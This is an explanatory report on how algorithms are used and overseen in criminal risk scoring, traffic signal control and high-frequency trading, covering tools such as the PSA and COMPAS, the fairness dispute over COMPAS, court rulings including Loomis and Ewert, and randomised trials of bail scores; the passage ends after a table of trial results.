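# Algorithms in sentencing, traffic control and trading: what they decide and who oversees them

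## What it means for a machine to control a decision

Courts, road authorities and financial firms use algorithms to make, or help make, decisions that people once made unaided. An algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns inputs into an output. It can be a points table on paper or a trained model with billions of internal numbers. In many American criminal courts, the judge sees a risk score, which estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. In several hundred towns and cities, computers adjust the length of green lights to the traffic they measure. On financial exchanges, programs choose the price, size and timing of a large share of orders, and the fastest firms, called high-frequency traders, react within millionths of a second.

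"The machine decides" can mean different things in sentencing, traffic control and trading. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish several kinds of output. A prediction estimates an unknown value from known ones. A recommendation suggests an action, which a person then weighs. A decision takes effect with no human intervention. The Commission's example is recruitment software that suggests whom to hire. Its output is a recommendation if a recruiter evaluates it, and a decision if the firm applies it automatically. The code can be identical in both cases, so one needs to know how the output is used as well as how the software works.

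### From points tables to language models

The simplest tool is a points table. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) includes part of one for credit scoring. An applicant with a monthly income between 3,000 and 5,000 gets −3 points. An applicant who has never paid a bill 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points, one who has done so once gets −13, and one who has done so twice or more gets −29. Anyone can check that an applicant with that income and one such late payment scores −16 on these two rows.

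A person could write such a table from experience. Lenders more often derive the points from a statistical formula, commonly logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here the x's are the inputs (income, late payments), the b's are weights, and p is the estimated probability of the outcome. People choose the inputs and the shape of the formula, and the computer finds the weights that best fit past cases. If the designers scale and round those weights, they have a points table again. American judges use a risk assessment tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before trial. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, its designers apparently built it in roughly this way, estimating the weights of its nine factors by logistic regression and rounding the results to whole numbers.

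Machine learning means fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Broadly defined, it includes logistic regression, which is one reason for the confusion over names. With a decision tree, the computer also selects which questions to ask and in what order, such as whether the person is under 25 and, if so, whether they have earlier arrests. A random forest combines many decision trees. Neural networks go further by constructing their own features from raw data instead of relying on inputs that a person has defined. A language model is a neural network that processes and generates text, trained to predict the next piece of a sentence.

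Poretschkin and Naeven turn this progression into a scale, graded by how much the data shape the path from input to output. Rules that people write out in full are level 0, logistic regression is level 1, methods in which the data select the inputs from a predefined list are level 2, decision trees are level 3, and neural networks and language models are level 4. The scale loosely tracks how hard the result is to inspect, though it does not measure accuracy. A defence lawyer can recompute a points score in a minute, but nobody can do that with a large neural network.

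People apply the label "AI" to the whole range of methods, old and new. In criminal justice, they mostly apply it to older ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most risk tools in use around the world appear to rest on classical statistics. The only advanced machine-learning system they could identify in real use was a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board. In traffic control, the label has been added to a long-established product. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's signals, has used a program named SCOOT for more than 30 years, and SCOOT's developer, TRL Software, now sells the current version as "SCOOT 8AI".

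Lawyers have struggled with the boundary too. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, defines an AI system by its capacity to "infer" how to produce outputs. An early draft listed general statistical methods among the techniques that counted. A later compromise text named logistic regression as a form of machine learning, but the final definition names no technique. The Commission's non-binding guidelines later excluded systems that improve or speed up "linear or logistic regression methods". Poretschkin and Naeven find this passage confusing, with reason, because it can be read to mean either that the Act covers no scorecard built on regression, or that fitting the weights to data is already inference and the Act does cover these scorecards. The difference matters because the Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, which carry the heaviest duties.

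The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers any system that automates decisions, whether or not it contains AI. This scope makes sense for anyone interested in control, because a simple formula whose result takes effect automatically has more power over the outcome than a sophisticated model whose advice a person is free to ignore.

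### Where the person stands

A person's involvement is usually called "human in the loop", a phrase that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three fields. In aviation, the human in the loop was a user who had to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, someone who had to authorise a grave action; and in machine learning, someone whose responses helped to train the model. Writers still use the phrase in all three senses. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to settle the matter by asking whether the system would still produce its result if the person did nothing.

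A human is in the loop when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. Their example is a judge who receives a risk score. Whatever the score, there is no sentence until the judge passes one, and the judge can also draw on legal reasoning and on knowledge of the case that the formula lacks.

A human is "on the loop" when a machine's decision takes effect without anyone's approval, but a person is watching who could prevent or change the result. Adaptive traffic signals work this way. The computer adjusts the timings all day without human approval, while staff in TfL's control centre can respond through the signal system when there is an incident on the road.

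A system that needs a person's approval can look much like one that only lets a person veto, but the difference matters a great deal. Baum and Laux cite a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. If the operator is away, the computer does not act at level 5 but does at level 6.

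Some systems act too fast for either arrangement, so people set limits beforehand and the system acts within them. A trading firm might cap any single order at 10,000 shares. If its program generates an order for 50,000, an automatic check called a pre-trade control blocks it before it reaches the exchange. Nobody reviews the order at that point, but someone chose the limit earlier and can change it later. Baum and Laux class this as an "anticipatory" form of human on the loop, but concede that it is a different kind of control because it governs which decisions are possible and cannot correct a particular one. They also require that people can revisit the limit during the system's life, since otherwise it is simply part of the design.

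One machine can combine all these arrangements. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before the driver could react, within settings the driver may have adjusted in advance. The question of whether a human is in the loop has to be about lane changes, routes or braking, because it makes little sense for the car as a whole.

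### Overrides and automation bias

An override is a person's decision to depart from what the system recommended or did. A judge overrides a score by ordering release where the tool indicated detention, and a traffic operator overrides the computer by replacing its timings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) states that an overseer must understand enough to see that an intervention is necessary and have enough control to carry it out. The EDPS adds that formal authority may not be enough, because operators may hold back if they feel unqualified to challenge the system or fear the consequences of overruling it when it later turns out to have been right.

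People can also fail to notice that there is anything to override. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should count against it. The problem is older than modern AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers had documented it well in settings such as aviation before the Act, and that it is the only psychological bias the Act mentions by name.

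In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. The product was a simulation, so these figures do not carry over directly to hospitals, let alone to courts or control rooms.

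In the mammogram study, researchers could measure the bias because they knew the right answer for every image, but there is no known right answer for a criminal sentence. Police in Durham, England, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool and treats this as a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of bias, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Laux and Ruschemeier see the same difficulty in enforcing the law, because for many decisions it is hard, perhaps impossible, to establish what an unbiased person would have concluded.

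If a person approves whatever the machine proposes, the process is automatic in effect, even though it formally requires human approval. Baum and Laux would still call this a human in the loop, but they would deny that it amounts to oversight.

### Four questions and three clocks

To find out who controls a decision, one can put four questions to the system behind it.

1. Who sets its goal? Somebody chooses what the system should predict or improve, and where to draw the line. A formula may put a defendant's chance of reoffending at 35%, but it cannot settle whether 35% is "high risk". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call that a normative choice. A lower threshold produces more false positives (here, people whom the tool flags and who would not have reoffended), and a higher one misses more of those who would.
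2. Who takes the individual decision? Baum and Laux's test helps here: take the person away and see whether the result still occurs.
3. Who can stop it in time? This may be a person or another automatic control. What counts is whether it can act before the harm occurs.
4. Who answers afterwards? It could be the judge, the road authority, the trading firm or the company that supplied the software. Gaube and colleagues warn of structures that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Some laws, the AI Act among them, now demand human oversight for certain systems.

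The third question depends heavily on how much time is available. A judge who doubts a risk score can adjourn, ask for a report and pass sentence days later. The delay may keep the defendant in custody, but it gives the judge time to read, hear argument and reconsider.

A traffic signal gives a person only seconds to intervene. In Britain the amber light before red lasts three seconds. Shortly before each signal change, SCOOT calculates whether to make it earlier, make it later or leave it alone, in steps of one to four seconds. An operator could follow these adjustments at a single junction, but nobody could approve every change across a city. A queue that builds up over several minutes does leave time to notice and step in.

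Algorithmic trading is too fast for a person to check each order. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse reports in *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) that the shortest possible interval between a price message leaving its derivatives market and a trader's order arriving is 2,787 nanoseconds, a little under three millionths of a second. For the most active products, about ten firms react in under 2,830 nanoseconds. Using older data from London, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) found in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* that races between traders to reach the same price most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a light, which is about 90,000 times the German exchange's minimum interval. A trader at a screen can therefore stop later orders but cannot vet one already on its way.

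AI agents are newer systems that carry out chains of actions by themselves. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England argued that relying on a human in the loop for everything they do is "unlikely to be realistic". As of June 2026, trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but Breeden warned that this could change quickly.

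## How a criminal risk score is calculated

American judges use risk scores when deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and when choosing a sentence after a conviction. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is designed for the pretrial decision and has no role in sentencing. It is still the easiest tool to start with, because anyone can look up how it assigns every point.

### One defendant before trial

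Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. The defendant has an earlier charge still pending and one previous conviction for a misdemeanour (American law divides crimes into misdemeanours and the more serious felonies). The defendant has never been convicted of a violent crime, missed a court date or been sentenced to jail or prison. A pretrial officer can find all of this in court and police records.

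The PSA needs nine such facts, none of which requires an interview, but some other tools do require one. An example is the VPRAI, a pretrial tool that originated in Virginia. The *VPRAI Interview Guide* (2021) from Siskiyou County, California, includes questions about the defendant's job, income, drug use and mental health, how long they have lived at their current address, and with whom. The answers take time to collect, and the officer may be unable to check them.

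The PSA produces one result each for missing a court hearing, any new arrest before trial and a new arrest for violence. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which promotes the tool and helps courts run it.

| Fact about the defendant | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
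| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Current offence not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
| **Total points** | **2** | **6** | **2** |
| **Result in the report** | **3 out of 6** | **4 out of 6** | **no flag** |

Published tables convert the point totals into the results in the last row. Two points for missed hearings become a score of 3, five or six points for new arrests become a score of 4, and the violence flag appears at four points.

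Small differences in the facts change the results. If the defendant were 23, the two points for age would not apply and the score for new arrests would drop to 3. If the arrest had been for assault, the two points for a current violent offence would bring the last column to four, and the report would carry a violence flag. Half of the six points for new arrests come from the pending charge, which no court has tried yet. If prosecutors had dropped that charge the day before, the defendant would have scored 2 for missed hearings and 3 for new arrests.

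The designers derived the points from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. One of them, Christopher Lowenkamp, explains in a 2019 fact sheet from Stanford Law School that they rounded the odds ratios from their regressions to whole numbers. An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. In the formula given earlier it equals e^b, so a weight of b = 0.69 doubles the odds. In a logistic regression the weights add up, so the odds ratios multiply. A table that adds rounded odds ratios therefore departs somewhat from the regression, but its whole numbers are easy to score. Only tests on new cases can show how much accuracy the table loses.

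The arithmetic is simple, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid courts from calculating the scores by hand, to avoid human error. Software such as the *PSA Scoring App* calculates them and prepares the report. The rules also require each report to show all nine facts and keep the three results separate, so a defence lawyer can check every entry.

The software also looks up the scores in a "release conditions matrix", a table that matches them to conditions of release. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, each local court system has to write its own table. A score of 4 is therefore calculated the same way everywhere but can lead to different advice in neighbouring counties. In the examples in Fresno County's *Public Safety Assessment*, a defendant who scores 1 for missed hearings and 2 for new arrests is released on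 a promise to return, while one who scores 5 and 6 is supervised by pretrial services. The county also translates scores into success rates, such as 89% for a 1 on missed hearings and 85% for a 2 on new arrests.

### Tools used at sentencing

The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) dates from the 1990s and is one of the most widely used tools for sentencing and probation. An assessor interviews the offender, reads the file and scores 54 items covering areas such as criminal history, work, money, family, friends and drug use. Each item counts for at most one point. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that its designers, who came from clinical psychology and criminology, based the form of the calculation on theory and earlier research instead of having a computer learn it from data.

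COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is sold by Equivant, formerly Northpointe. It combines criminal records with answers to a long questionnaire and rates risk from 1 to 10. Equivant does not publish the full formula, so defendants cannot recalculate their scores as they can with the PSA. Researchers have closely approximated the formula with a simple weighted sum. Wisconsin's Supreme Court has allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, within limits.

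In 1994 Virginia's legislature asked the state's sentencing commission to identify the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders bound for prison or jail, so that judges could give them other punishments. The resulting risk worksheet went statewide in 2002, and the commission later split it into one version for drug offences and one for larceny and fraud. It applies only to people for whom the sentencing guidelines already recommend incarceration. In the year to June 2025, 4,225 offenders were assessed, and 49% of them were recommended for an alternative.

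Youth weighs heavily in Virginia's formula. The Washington Informer reported that a defendant got 13 points for being under 30, while one over 30 who had been to prison at least five times got 9 for that history. These figures apparently come from the earlier version of the worksheet. The weighting makes some statistical sense, since people tend to commit fewer crimes as they age, but a judge might well see youth as a reason for leniency.

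Virginia also scores sex offenders, and for them a high score can lengthen the sentence. At 28 points or more, the guidelines always recommend prison, and the top of the recommended range rises by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on the score. A range that would normally end at ten years can end at 15, 20 or 40. The bottom and midpoint of the range don't change.

A 2010 Pennsylvania law required the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk tool. The commission approved the fifth draft by seven votes to two, over objections that the tool relied on discriminatory data and could put more people in prison, the Associated Press reported in *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). The tool adds up points for age, gender, juvenile record, and the number and type of both earlier and current convictions. Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.1* classifies fewer than 5 points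 as low risk and 12 or more as high risk, and it expressly disavows using the tool to increase punishment.

The judge sees neither the score nor the category. Under Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.5*, the sentencing form carries the words "Additional Information Recommended" if the offender falls in the low or high band, and no notation if the score is typical. This is meant to prompt a fuller report on the person without attaching a label. But about 18% of offenders fall in the low band and about 4% in the high one, so a judge who sees the notation and guesses "low" will be right roughly four times in five.

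All of these tools are, or appear to be, simple sums. The known exception is the random forest used by Pennsylvania's parole board, which plays no part in sentencing. Simulations give mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest this is because machine learning gains most on images, sound and text, where the patterns are intricate, whereas a criminal case supplies a short list of facts such as age, record and employment. If the gain is small, courts have little reason to accept a model that nobody can check by hand.

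### Where courts use them in 2026

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as using the PSA statewide, along with many counties and cities elsewhere, including Los Angeles County and Cook County, which contains Chicago. The newest entries, in California, North Carolina and South Dakota, date from 2026. The PSA also has competitors. *Where Are PRAI Being Used* gives an undated count, probably from around 2019, of 11 whole states and 178 counties in other states using one of the common pretrial tools.

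Sentencing has no comparable register. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) lists states with some form of risk assessment at sentencing, including Alabama, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Hawaii and Illinois, and Colorado for sex offenders. Virginia's worksheets remain in use. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page still lists the instrument that took effect in July 2020.

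In England and Wales, judges receive risk scores through the probation service. Its officers use the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, a statistical formula that relies mainly on age, sex and criminal record, and a much longer assessment called OASys, which also covers matters such as housing, work and drug use. They draw on both when they write pre-sentence reports. The Ministry of Justice was testing a successor to OASys in 2025.

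### How well the scores predict

The share of correct predictions can mislead when the crime being predicted is rare. If 5% of a group go on to commit a violent crime, a tool that labels everybody "safe" is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the people who commit one. A tool that does flag people can produce many false positives. Pennsylvania's draft included a separate scale for crimes against a person, which slightly under 5% of offenders went on to commit, so most people the scale might flag would never have committed one. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) records that the commission first dropped the high-risk half of the scale because of false positives and then dropped the rest.

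Researchers mostly report the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. The AUC is convenient for comparing tools because it doesn't require a cut-off.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the results of three reviews. For six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine tools used at sentencing, it ranged from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so small samples probably account for some of the extremes. An older analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

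An AUC of 0.70 means that when a person who reoffended is compared with one who did not, the one who did not has the higher score three times out of ten. That is clearly better than guessing, but it is a weak basis for confidence about any one defendant.

The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. If a tool's makers doubled every estimate, turning 10% into 20% and 30% into 60%, the AUC would not change. Checking calibration would catch the error. A tool is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it assigns a 10% risk reoffend, and the same holds at other risk levels. A judge who reads that people with a given score succeed 85% of the time is relying on calibration, but according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report it.

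### What counts as reoffending, and as high risk

No tool can measure crime directly. The PSA predicts arrest, and it counts a written summons to court as an arrest. Police arrest some innocent people, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. This gap between crime and arrest would matter less if it were the same for everyone, but it depends on where the police patrol and whom they stop.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 released defendants, and 400 in each district commit a new crime. Police arrest 200 of them in the first district, which is more heavily policed, and 100 in the second. A tool fitted to these arrests will put the average risk at 20% in the first district and 10% in the second, although the same number of defendants reoffended in both. A validation study will not reveal the mistake, because it checks the predictions against the same kind of arrests. The data also have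 another gap, because nobody can see what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them.

Pennsylvania's commission tried to reduce the problem. It counts a new arrest in the three years after sentencing or release only if it leads to a conviction, and it scores earlier convictions instead of earlier arrests. It also left out race and the offender's county, which many commentators saw as a stand-in for race. Convictions are better evidence of guilt than arrests, but they still begin with somebody's decision to arrest.

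Different bodies then decide where "high risk" begins. In Virginia, the legislature set a quota of the lowest-risk 25%. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism* apply to people already in prison; on its general scales, "high" starts at 44 points for men and 50 for women. The PSA's designers fixed its six-point scales and violence flag, but county officials decide what consequences the results carry.

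In Pennsylvania, the commission and its reviewers disagreed openly about where to draw the lines. The commission had set them one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above and below the average score, which put about 16% of offenders in the high-risk group. It defended the method as a way to avoid a "political/unsystematic process" of trading one kind of error against another. Master's students from Carnegie Mellon University, who reviewed the tool at the commission's request, recommended raising the high-risk line from 10 points to 12. The commission objected that this would cut the high-risk group to under 5% of offenders, but then voted for it. The students had the stronger argument, because a line based on standard deviation trades false positives against missed reoffenders as any other line does, but hides the trade.

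The review also exposed a disagreement about what an error is. In one test, the commission's data covered 45,852 offenders, and the tool placed 22,914 of them in the higher-risk group. Of those, 11,947 (52%) reoffended, so the students concluded that nearly half of the high-risk predictions were wrong. The commission replied that 15,454 people in the sample had reoffended and that the tool had picked out 77% of them. Both calculations use the same 11,947 people, but the students divided by the number of people the tool had flagged, while the commission divided by the number who had reoffended.

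### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the same ambiguity, applied to race, produced the best-known controversy about risk scores. Journalists at the American news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Their article, *Machine Bias*, treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had such a score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

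Northpointe, as the company was then called, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge has a score and wants to know what it means, so the company looked at everyone with a medium or high score. About 63% of the black defendants in that group reoffended, as did about 59% of the white defendants. By this measure, a score meant roughly the same thing regardless of race, and if anything the tool was slightly harder on white defendants.

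Both sides' figures were correct, as a hypothetical tool that assesses two groups of 1,000 people each can help show. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend, 500 in Group A and 200 in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags (60%) | 300 | 120 |
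| Everyone whom the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| **False positive rate** | **200 / 500 = 40%** | **80 / 800 = 10%** |

A member of Group A who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to be flagged as a member of Group B who would not have. The tool passes Northpointe's test but shows a large disparity on ProPublica's. The disparity arises arithmetically because Group A has more reoffenders. The tool therefore flags more people in Group A and wrongly flags more of them, and those errors fall on a smaller number of people who do not reoffend.

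The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and TPR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but a different p, their false positive rates must differ unless the tool makes no false positives. In Broward County, about 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended by ProPublica's measure. From those rates, Northpointe's PPV figures and the observed TPRs (72% and 52%), the formula gives ProPublica's false positive rates of 45% and 23%, apart from rounding differences.

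Leaving race out of the inputs, as COMPAS did, does not prevent racial disparities in the scores, because other inputs can carry some of the same information. For instance, black defendants in American data tend to be younger, so a formula that adds points for youth will add them more often for black defendants.

Leaving out a characteristic can harm the group the omission is meant to protect, as Pennsylvania's commission found with gender. In its data, 35% of men and 26% of women reoffended. A formula that ignored gender put 14.0% of women in the high-risk band instead of 7.9%, and 17.3% in the low-risk band instead of 30.5%, while the results for men stayed the same. The commission kept gender in the formula. On race, it reports that the tool is about equally accurate for different groups and, when wrong, somewhat underestimates the risk of black offenders. This resembles Northpointe's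 defence and does not answer ProPublica's question.

A court system could equalise the false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each group. To bring Group A's rate down to 10%, it would have to raise that group's cut-off until the tool wrongly flagged 50 people instead of 200. The tool would then miss more of Group A's reoffenders, and two people with the same score would get different treatment because of their group. In the United States, doing this by race would also invite a constitutional challenge.

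Which measure should count for more depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. If they are sent to jail, the 200 harmless members of Group A are jailed too, and ProPublica's measure should count for most. If a flag leads only to a fuller report or an offer of drug treatment, it matters more that the flag means the same for everyone. However, both measures depend on the recorded rates of reoffending being accurate. If Group A has more recorded reoffenders partly because the police watch it more closely, policing accounts for some of the gap between 500 and 200, and a flag doesn't mean the same in both groups even though it seems to.

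## What judges may do with a risk score, and what they do

Kentucky's legislature requires sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment. Indiana's highest court only encourages them to use one, and some other states leave the choice to the judge. The best-known limits on how much a score may count come from Wisconsin, where Eric Loomis challenged a sentencing decision that mentioned his COMPAS results.

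### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse charged Loomis with five offences and argued that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea deal allowed the judge to consider the other three charges. A corrections officer prepared a pre-sentence report that included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales, for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

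The report included a caution that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway as factors in the sentence. The judge said he ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision), and the risk tools, which suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

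Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the score had violated his constitutional right to a fair procedure, known as due process, in three ways. Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, so he could not test its accuracy. The score described a group of similar offenders, although he had a right to a sentence based on his own case. And COMPAS took gender into account.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, the justices reasoned that Loomis had seen everything the sentencing judge had. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any errors.

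A defendant who can check the inputs can catch a clerical mistake, but still cannot show that the formula gives too much weight to a correct answer. The formula's secrecy also hampered the justices. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it compared each offender with others of the same sex, and nobody in court could determine who was right. The justices still held that using gender makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender.

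On the second argument, the court accepted that a score can identify a high-risk group but not a high-risk person. It found no violation as long as the judge weighs other evidence and remains free to disagree with the score. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

The court therefore allowed judges to consider a score as one factor in diverting low-risk offenders from prison, in assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and in setting the conditions of that supervision. The score may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe, and judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

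These distinctions are hard to maintain, because diverting someone from prison is itself a decision about imprisonment. A high score can also lead to prison indirectly, since the court lets judges treat it as evidence that supervision would be unsafe, and prison is usually what remains if a judge rules out supervision. This is true even if the rule is read as letting judges use a low score to keep a person out of prison but not a high score to send a person there.

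Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion. A judge may "consider" a score, meaning weigh it with everything else, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. An appeal court has only the judge's own account to go on when it applies this distinction. Loomis's judge said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the assessment, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but he had already read the score, and people are bad at judging what influenced them. Only a comparison of many cases can show whether scores change decisions.

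### Warnings without a measure

Since *Loomis*, every Wisconsin pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment must carry a written notice of the limits on its use. The notice should also give five warnings:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
- Scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
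- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its makers designed it for corrections staff, for decisions such as treatment and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court expected others to update the list as evidence came in.

A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis*, argues that the warnings will not work. They call for scepticism without indicating how much, so a judge who takes them seriously might treat a score of 8 as a 7 or a 4, or ignore it. The warning on race mentions "questions" but cites no study or figure, although ProPublica had published its error rates two months before the ruling. The comment also points to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, even when it is a poor guide. It recommends excluding tools whose makers keep the method secret, or limiting their use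 until more studies exist.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers. Northpointe offered to file a brief explaining it, but the court refused. Abrahamson would have required every sentencing judge to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That seems a lot to ask of trial judges if the state's highest court could not find out how the tool worked.

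The criticism about weight is sound. Judges would benefit from a notice stating how many of every 100 Wisconsin offenders with a given score later reoffended, but in 2016 the state had not done the study needed to calculate that figure.

### Canada puts the duty on the agency

Two years later, the Supreme Court of Canada faced a similar gap in the evidence. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested these tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service had known of doubts about such tools since 2000. It had investigated some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous inmates, but it had not researched these five.

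In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges held that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken the law. The statute requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible, and the majority held that this covers test scores. Ewert did not have to prove that his scores were wrong, and his own expert could not say whether the cultural bias was slight or severe. It was enough that the service had good reason to doubt the tools, could have checked them and did not. The two dissenting judges thought the statute required only accurate record-keeping.

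Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous inmates. The ruling rests on a statute that binds the prison service and concerns decisions inside the prison system, such as security levels, temporary absences and parole recommendations, so it doesn't set rules for how Canadian judges use risk scores at sentencing.

In both *Loomis* and the Canadian case, nobody had shown that the tool worked for the population in question. Wisconsin's court responded by warning the judge, while Canada's held the prison service responsible for finding out whether it did. A prison service can do that work because it has records on thousands of people, whereas a judge deciding one case has neither the data nor the time.

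### Two randomised trials of bail decisions

The most reliable evidence on what judges do with scores comes from decisions before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings at which the judge would receive the PSA's scores and a recommendation based on them. The judge then either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signature alone. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, 948 with the scores and 943 without.

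*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a second trial, in four Utah counties. Utah's judges made this first decision alone and on paper, without a hearing or arguments from either side. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in randomly chosen cases, the PSA.

The table follows from the counts and percentages in the two papers.

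| | Dane County, without PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matches the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Released without cash bail, all cases | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Released without cash bail when the PSA favours it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Released without cash bail when the PSA does not | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

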